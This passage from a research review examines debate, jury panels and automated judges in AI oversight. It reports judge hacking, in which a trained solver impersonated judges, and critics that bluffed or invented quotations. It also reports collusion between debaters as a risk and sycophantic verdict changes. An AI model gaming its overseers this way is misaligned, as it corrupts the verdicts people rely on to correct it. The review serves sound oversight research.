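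The studies conflict most sharply over personas and planted beliefs. Rahman and colleagues' personas lifted GPT-4o's accuracy to 78.5%, while the commercial models with planted beliefs in Carro and colleagues' later study ended between 51% and 61%. Carro and colleagues suggest that their planted beliefs overrode more of the models' knowledge. The questions also explain a lot of the difference. Carro and colleagues designed each general belief to point to an answer and planted the false one in half of the runs, so a model that always followed its planted belief would score about 50%. In the technology study, people with the wrong general belief started at about 30% and people with the right one at about 65%. On the COVID-19 claims, sceptical and mainstream judges were about equally accurate before any debate (62% and 64%). A sceptic's doubts about masks, for example, don't settle whether cloth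 is worse than surgical fabric.

This also limits what the earlier study can show about belief bias. Debate helped sceptics as much as it helped others, but their scepticism had barely affected their answers in the first place.

Debate improved human judges' accuracy in all the studies, and consultancy didn't. The results for automated judges fit a pattern from the experiments by Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, in which automated judges gained most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues think debate works best when it supplies missing information and less well when it has to change an existing belief. If they are right, a quiz on facts that the judge has already memorised is a poor test of debate and a poor guide to oversight, where nobody has the answer in advance.

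### When a majority vote helps

Instead of correcting each judge, a developer could ask several and go with the majority. Suppose three judges each have a chance p of being right and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = p²(3 − 2p).

| Each judge right | Majority of three right | Majority of seven right |
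|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% |

Voting makes a panel more accurate than one judge only if individual judges are right more than half the time. On a question that misleads most people, a panel is less accurate than one judge, and a larger panel is less accurate still.

A panel can do slightly worse than a single judge even when the judges are better than chance on average. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the misleading half, or 60% overall. A panel of three scores 97.2% on the easy half and 21.6% on the misleading half, which averages 59.4%.

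Panels are good at reducing noise, but voting also amplifies a bias that every judge shares. If every judge favours the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a panel of three favours it 64.8% of the time and a panel of seven 71%. A reward model trained on the panel's verdicts would learn a stronger preference for length than one trained on a single judge's.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

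Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for how much a panel steadies the verdict when its members' errors overlap. With K judges, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and a panel of three has a third of a single judge's variance. If ρ is 1, the bracket equals K, which cancels the 1/K, and the extra judges add nothing. At ρ = 0.5, three judges are worth 1.5 independent ones, seven are worth 1.75, and no number of them is worth more than 2. The formula describes scatter only. A panel can be very steady and wrong.

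Laddha and colleagues tested how well 16 small language models could judge whether answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct, collecting 64,824 verdicts for each set-up. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time. Its lead of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, majority voting would have raised the panel's accuracy to about 97%, so they must have shared nearly all of their mistakes.

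Those five judges came from only two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so the panels had little variety. The judges were also given the reference answer, which made their task much easier than oversight. Letting the models discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy in every set-up. The most accurate discussion, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, reached 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. Laddha and colleagues suspect that a plain right-or-wrong verdict gives the models little to discuss, so a judge that was right can adopt another's confident mistake.

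Models from different companies may still make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. They expected such different designs to fail in different places. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the human raters' labels. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. On most tests with graded scales, the models gave lower marks on average than people did, so some of the shared errors may reflect a similar strictness in marking.

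### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues formed 72 panels of three from people who had separately read the same debate. When they weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the share of panels with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). The 65.3% was the highest accuracy people reached in the study.

Most of that rise comes from the debate, since both figures are for panels. The effect of voting shows in the difference between individuals and panels after the debate. Individuals were right 58.6% of the time. Given that accuracy, the independent-judges formula predicts 62.8% for panels, and panels with equal votes reached 62.5%. The margin of error is about 11 points, so 72 panels are too few to establish such a close match. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the number of panels that were right from 45 to 47.

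Confidence helped a little, which makes sense because accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0% when the researchers kept only the human verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But neither voting nor weighting corrected for shared misconceptions. The weighted vote after the debate was right 44.4% of the time when most panel members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86.1% when most had started with the right one.

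Discussing a debate in a group did not make people more accurate. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people discussed the debate with two language models arguing opposite sides, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. The groups that chose job candidates in the study by Córdova and colleagues had much more to tell each other than people who have all read the same debate, because each member held facts that the others lacked.

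### Panels of models

The judges on the automated panels were given either a true or a false belief. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and judges with the false belief had it in the other half. After reading the debate, the judges exchanged arguments and answered again.

| Panel | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.0% |
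| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Three copies that had to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The last row counts group decisions, and the others count individual judges. Only the last two changes were statistically significant. The drop among copies that had to agree may be partly due to the scoring, because the researchers scored groups that never agreed (4.1%) as wrong.

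Judges in the minority sometimes gave in. In panels of three identical judges, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer switched 26% of the time, and one that was alone in holding the wrong answer switched 18% of the time. In mixed panels of three, the figures were 19% and 26%. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive among identical judges, which would be a problem for a method that relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell. However, the difference between 26% and 18% in the identical panels could be due to chance.

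The study also doesn't show why the mixed panels did better. Their members differed in both underlying model and demographic persona, and they were more accurate than the Claude panels even before the debate. The seven-judge mixed panels also lost 3 points of accuracy during the debate, so half of their later gain from discussion only restored their starting accuracy.

Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to final accuracy, with either voting or discussion. The researchers didn't test the panel a developer would be most likely to use, a simple vote among different models with no planted beliefs. Rao and Callison-Burch's results are a reason to expect less from such a panel than the formula for independent judges predicts.

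### The argument for juries

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the argument is that judges make systematic errors, which can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury could reduce this risk. The risk depends on how the judge does on the worst claim a debater can reach, which average accuracy doesn't show.

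In recursive debate the two sides keep narrowing their dispute until a single small claim decides it, as in the earlier example of counting prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater can steer toward any one of 20 such claims, and a judge has a 10% chance of being wrong about each. A judge who is right 90% of the time sounds reliable, but the chance that at least one of the 20 claims would fool this judge is

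1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%.

With a jury of three whose errors are independent, each claim has a 2.8% chance of fooling the majority, and the chance that at least one of the 20 fools it is 43%. With seven jurors, that chance is about 5%. Against an opponent who can look for weak spots, extra jurors help far more than the rise in average accuracy from 90% to 99.7% suggests. But if the jurors all have the same blind spots, that chance stays at 88% however many jurors there are. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore expect larger juries not to help when the members share a bias.

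The results from the panels of Claude copies fit that prediction, but Carro and colleagues' experiments don't test the main argument, because their debaters had to defend an assigned statement and couldn't look for a claim that the judges would get wrong. A proper test would let dishonest debaters choose where to take the dispute and count how often they found a claim that fooled most of the jury.

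## What can go wrong when automated judges replace people

The main argument for automated judges is that they can rate every answer in a training run. But each rating also changes the system being trained, so the more answers a judge rates, the more chances the system has to learn to exploit the judge's errors. This is called judge hacking, and it is the most studied danger of replacing people. Developers also have to deal with the judge's biases, the loss of human ratings to check it against, and the question of who is responsible for the outcome.

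### Why a good test score doesn't protect a judge

Developers usually test a judge on ordinary answers from a system that wasn't trained on that judge's verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the system can't solve a question, all its answers are wrong, and the judge at first accepts 5% of them. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. The table uses the idealised model of training from the start of the report, in which β measures how strongly training pushes the system toward higher reward.

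| β | Share of the system's answers that fool the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 5% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The judge has not changed and would still score 95% on the original test. On questions the system can solve, right answers also earn the reward, so the system can learn a harmless way to win approval. The danger is greatest where fooling the judge is easier than solving the problem.

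A trick that fools an automated judge on one question may also work on many others. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model on true answers to mathematics problems, it earned much more reward on the practice problems than on new ones. When they trained it on a judge's verdicts, that gap was much smaller. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a system could learn a trick from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

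### A critic that protects the judge

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main experiment tested whether a debate opponent could prevent judge hacking. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and didn't change during training. It judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge assessed it, and the critic's reward was the share of unfavourable verdicts. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run where they trained the model on them directly.

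When the solver was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to sound authoritative, declare problems flawed and write comments posing as the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the solver didn't develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts.

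| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain was only about two points, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton care more that the accuracy lasted. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

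Slower learning may explain some of the delay in hacking, though, because the debate version trained with a learning rate a quarter as large and half of its training went to the critic.

Other remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit it even faster. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak, and a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than none. The evidence on this last point conflicts, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton cite another team that imitated training by picking the best of many answers and found that a critic helped but optimising it added little.

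The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made it much easier to hack, even with a critic. When the solver could answer the critique, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the ordinary judge had been with one critique. This is encouraging for oversight, where judges will often be unable to solve the problem themselves. However, the critic often bluffed and sometimes invented quotations.

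### When the critic does the hacking

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers also told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because only objections earned a reward.

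Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the hacking got worse. The team's model could solve most of its easier problems before training, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton think this is why the team limited how long the model could reason. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

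A misleading critic may be tolerable if the developer only wants a better solver and discards the critic after training, but it is a serious problem if someone needs the verdict itself, for example to decide whether a system is safe to release. Training a critic to be honest is also hard. When the researchers rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard for the critic to change.

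Debate also assumes that both sides are trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two already misaligned systems could instead cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a system is likely to do that.

### Whether a better judge is enough

A developer might hope to avoid these problems by using a more capable judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined whether a judge's ability to resist hacking depends on its lead over the model being trained or on its own skill. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems, in twelve pairings with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges saw no reference answer and replied yes or no without reasoning.

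Each judge's threshold was set before training to accept 80% of right answers. For the smaller model, the judges then accepted more and more answers, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing.

| Judge | Model's accuracy, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 33% → 30% | 28% → 76% |
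| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 33% → 21% | 27% → 89% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |

When Wang used true answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller model still didn't improve detectably. Using automated judges therefore explains the large falls in accuracy but not the smaller model's lack of gains.

Judges that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones before training were generally fooled less after it (a correlation of −0.69 across the pairings). An ordinary test can therefore help a developer choose between judges, but it is a poor guide to how often the chosen judge will be fooled after training. The three judges in the middle of the table started with almost the same ranking ability and false acceptance rate, but finished with false acceptance rates between 76% and 89%. Even the best judge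 accepted nearly three times as many wrong answers after training as before.

Wang chose two comparisons in advance, and in both the judge with the larger lead was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. This counts against the idea that a judge's lead is what protects it. But twelve pairings are too few to distinguish between the two accounts, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised.

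Some of the mistakes the judges missed were simple. In one, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 rather than 41. Every step before the addition was correct, and the best judge accepted the answer. A judge that reasoned before answering might well have caught this, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest judges available. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and an independent replication would make the findings more secure.

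### Order, length and a judge's own style

Automated judges are also biased before any system has trained against them, though the biases change from one generation to the next. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the preference for answers in a particular position had almost disappeared from the five 2026 language models it tested, but remained in eight classifiers of the same kind as Jev, the classifier that Rao and Callison-Burch tested. All five language models, however, had a bias related to length.

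Length can sway judges in either direction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. As a good judge should, Claude and GPT-4o marked answers down for padding but still rewarded longer answers that were more complete.

People and models also seem to judge wordiness by different criteria. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared their ratings of how verbose answers were. The correlation with answer length was 0.87 for the models' ratings and 0.44 for the human ratings, so length accounts for about 76% of the variation in the models' ratings and 19% in people's. Perhaps people were reacting to unnecessary words rather than to length.

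The same work also found that automated judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour didn't. Length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm didn't explain the agreement. Swapping the order of answers or adding more judges won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

Automated judges can also show self-preference, a tendency to favour their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats this as especially worrying because it can directly undermine the validity of an evaluation. It would matter most if developers used current models to train their successors, since the judge and the model it evaluates would have much in common. However, *Judging the Judges* found that judges' preferences between model families varied and didn't consistently match the judge's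 own family.

Position bias has declined, which suggests that developers fix the biases they have measured. They are less able to fix a bias that nobody has thought to measure or whose cause nobody can find.

### Advocates before an automated court

A judge without any of these habits could still side with whoever argues better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested this with 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one human judge had dissented in each case, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree. Four language models wrote arguments for both parties. Then 20 AI judges, some of them the same model using different amounts of reasoning, decided about 24,000 disputes in which a different model argued each side.

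Because the advocates took sides at random, each should have won half the time against any opponent if the judges had considered only the merits. Instead, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge, and the strongest beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. The lowest figures are less striking than they look, because the measure counts any departure from 50% as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair of advocates, chance alone would produce an average of about 54%.

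| Judge | Stronger advocate won | Verdict changed when order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70% | 27% | 82% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

In the last two columns, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro, which was no longer available. The last column shows how often a judge changed its first verdict after reading only an argument for the other side.

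Reversing the order changed more than half of GPT-5-nano's verdicts, about as many as tossing a coin would. The other columns show that it wasn't independent, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first column. It resisted the better advocate mainly because it couldn't tell which advocate was better. Suttle and Lillis think the larger models resisted because they had reached their own conclusions. A developer who measured only how often the stronger side won would miss this difference.

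Siding with the better advocate can be right, since a good lawyer may raise a point that others miss. To see how much the content of the arguments mattered, Suttle and Lillis had the same model argue against itself and gave one copy an additional summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Legal content therefore has some effect on who wins, and style probably accounts for part of the rest.

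A judge can change its verdict when the order changes without favouring either position overall, which partly explains how order could have an effect when position bias has nearly gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, chose the first party 51% of the time. These cases were also close by design, so a small influence could tip them. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with order. When Gemini read a case without any arguments, it gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, so two independent readings would disagree up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time. That is more than the 11% of cases in which its choice of winner changed after a reversal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time. The same calculation gives 6%, well below the observed 18%, so order probably did matter for Claude.

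Another weakness was that Claude changed its verdict 55% of the time when an opposing argument came as a reply to a verdict it had just given, compared with 11% when it simply read the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. An oversight procedure that lets the losing side appeal to the same judge would have this problem, whereas one that presents both sides together largely avoids it.

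Nobody knows whether human judges would do better, and Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that answering this would require experiments on judges themselves. He worries that persuadable automated judges would favour whoever can afford the best advocate, but acknowledges that the justice system already has this inequality.

### Correcting the judge's figures

A developer may not need a perfect judge if the aim is only to know how often a system is right. It is enough to know how often the judge errs in each direction. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of right answers the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a fraction θ of the answers are right, the judge will accept

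θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR.

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the judge accepts 60% of answers, and tests show a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. The true rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 57%. The correction is small because the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to estimate how often a model fails. People label a small sample, the judge labels a much larger one, and the method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It keeps the error rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible, which helps most when those labels are scarce. A version that treats the judge's high- and low-confidence verdicts separately cut the mean squared error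 by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

No method can make up for a judge that barely distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. If the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 80%, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the result.

### What happens when the reference is wrong or out of date

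The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it can only bring the judge's figure into line with the human one. If 570 of 1,000 answers are right, a judge with rates close to those above might accept 513 of the right answers and 86 of the wrong ones. If those 86 wrong answers are confident and well written enough to fool the human labellers too, the labellers will mark 656 answers as right. Measured against their labels, the judge's TPR is 599/656 = 91% and its FPR is zero. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the corrected rate comes out at 66% instead of 57%.

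The correction also fails when the system has changed since people labelled its answers. Shen and colleagues assume that both samples come from the same model, but training changes the model. The best judge in Wang's experiment accepted 80% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones at the start. Suppose that 33% of answers are right both before and after training, and that the judge still accepts 80% of those after training but now accepts 47% of the wrong ones. It would then accept 58% of all answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of (0.58 − 0.16) / (0.80 − 0.16), or about 65%, so the developer would conclude that accuracy had nearly doubled when it hadn't changed.

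An automated judge can also miss more cases when the subject changes. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, built one to detect solutions that reach the right answer by guessing or searching instead of by a valid derivation. Of the cases that experts had identified among 300 solutions, the judge caught 76% in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry.

The judge flagged 31% of the chemistry solutions and the experts flagged 33%, but these totals were close because the judge's false alarms made up for the cases it missed. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 17% of sound solutions in mathematics. If a developer used the error rates from mathematics to correct the chemistry total, the estimate would fall to about 24%, further from the experts' 33% than the uncorrected 31%. Each subject has only about 100 solutions, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

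The remedy is to keep collecting human labels on the current system's answers, in every subject the judge covers. Estimating an FPR of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 wrong answers, each checked by someone who can tell it is wrong. This is practical for code or school mathematics, but such people may not exist for the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that researchers could use a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. This would reveal some hacking, but not errors that the stronger model shares with the judge.

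### Who answers for the verdict

Courts and arbitrators already face the question of who is responsible for an AI's decisions. Suttle describes an arbitration service, launched by the American Arbitration Association in 2026, in which the AI leads and a person reviews and validates its output. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitration award that an AI appeared to have largely drafted. Suttle argues that nobody can be held accountable when a model decides. The reasons the model gives may also not be what produced its verdict, so the parties lose the reasoned decision they are owed under the rule of law.

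The European Union's AI Act classes many AI systems used in the justice system as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
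- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as justice and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it doesn't directly cover a judge that a developer uses only to compute rewards in training.

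Awareness is the weakest item on the list. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people knew that the model made mistakes and still accepted more than 60% of its wrong answers. A reviewer who has a minute for each verdict and no independent way to check it is responsible for the verdict but has little control over it. This strengthens the case for having people write the rules and audit samples instead, which could be better oversight if the auditors have the time and knowledge to find mistakes and the authority to stop the system when they do.

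### Questions that have no answer key

All of these safeguards work best when a verdict can be right or wrong, but some of what judges decide depends on values. Suppose a coding agent can finish a job tonight by skipping a backup, or tomorrow by making one. A judge can be wrong about how likely the shortcut is to lose data, since that is a question of fact. But how much risk is worth taking to avoid a day's delay depends on what the owner of the data cares about. That question has no true label, so TPR and FPR can't be measured and the correction can't be applied.

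Similarly, in the split appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, experienced judges had read the same facts and law and disagreed. Societies give such questions to particular people partly because someone has to decide and then answer for the decision. If one model decided them all, it would follow its own leanings and settle every similar case the same way, and whoever chose the model would in effect have chosen the outcome.

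An automated judge can still help by predicting what people would prefer, and developers can test those predictions against real choices. But they have to decide whose choices to collect and whether the judge should copy them. Suttle cites a study by Posner and Saran in which GPT-4o was less influenced by sympathy for a defendant than real judges were. The researchers treated sympathy as legally irrelevant, so by their standard the model did better. Someone who thinks mercy belongs in a courtroom would say it did worse, and more accurate judging wouldn't resolve that disagreement.
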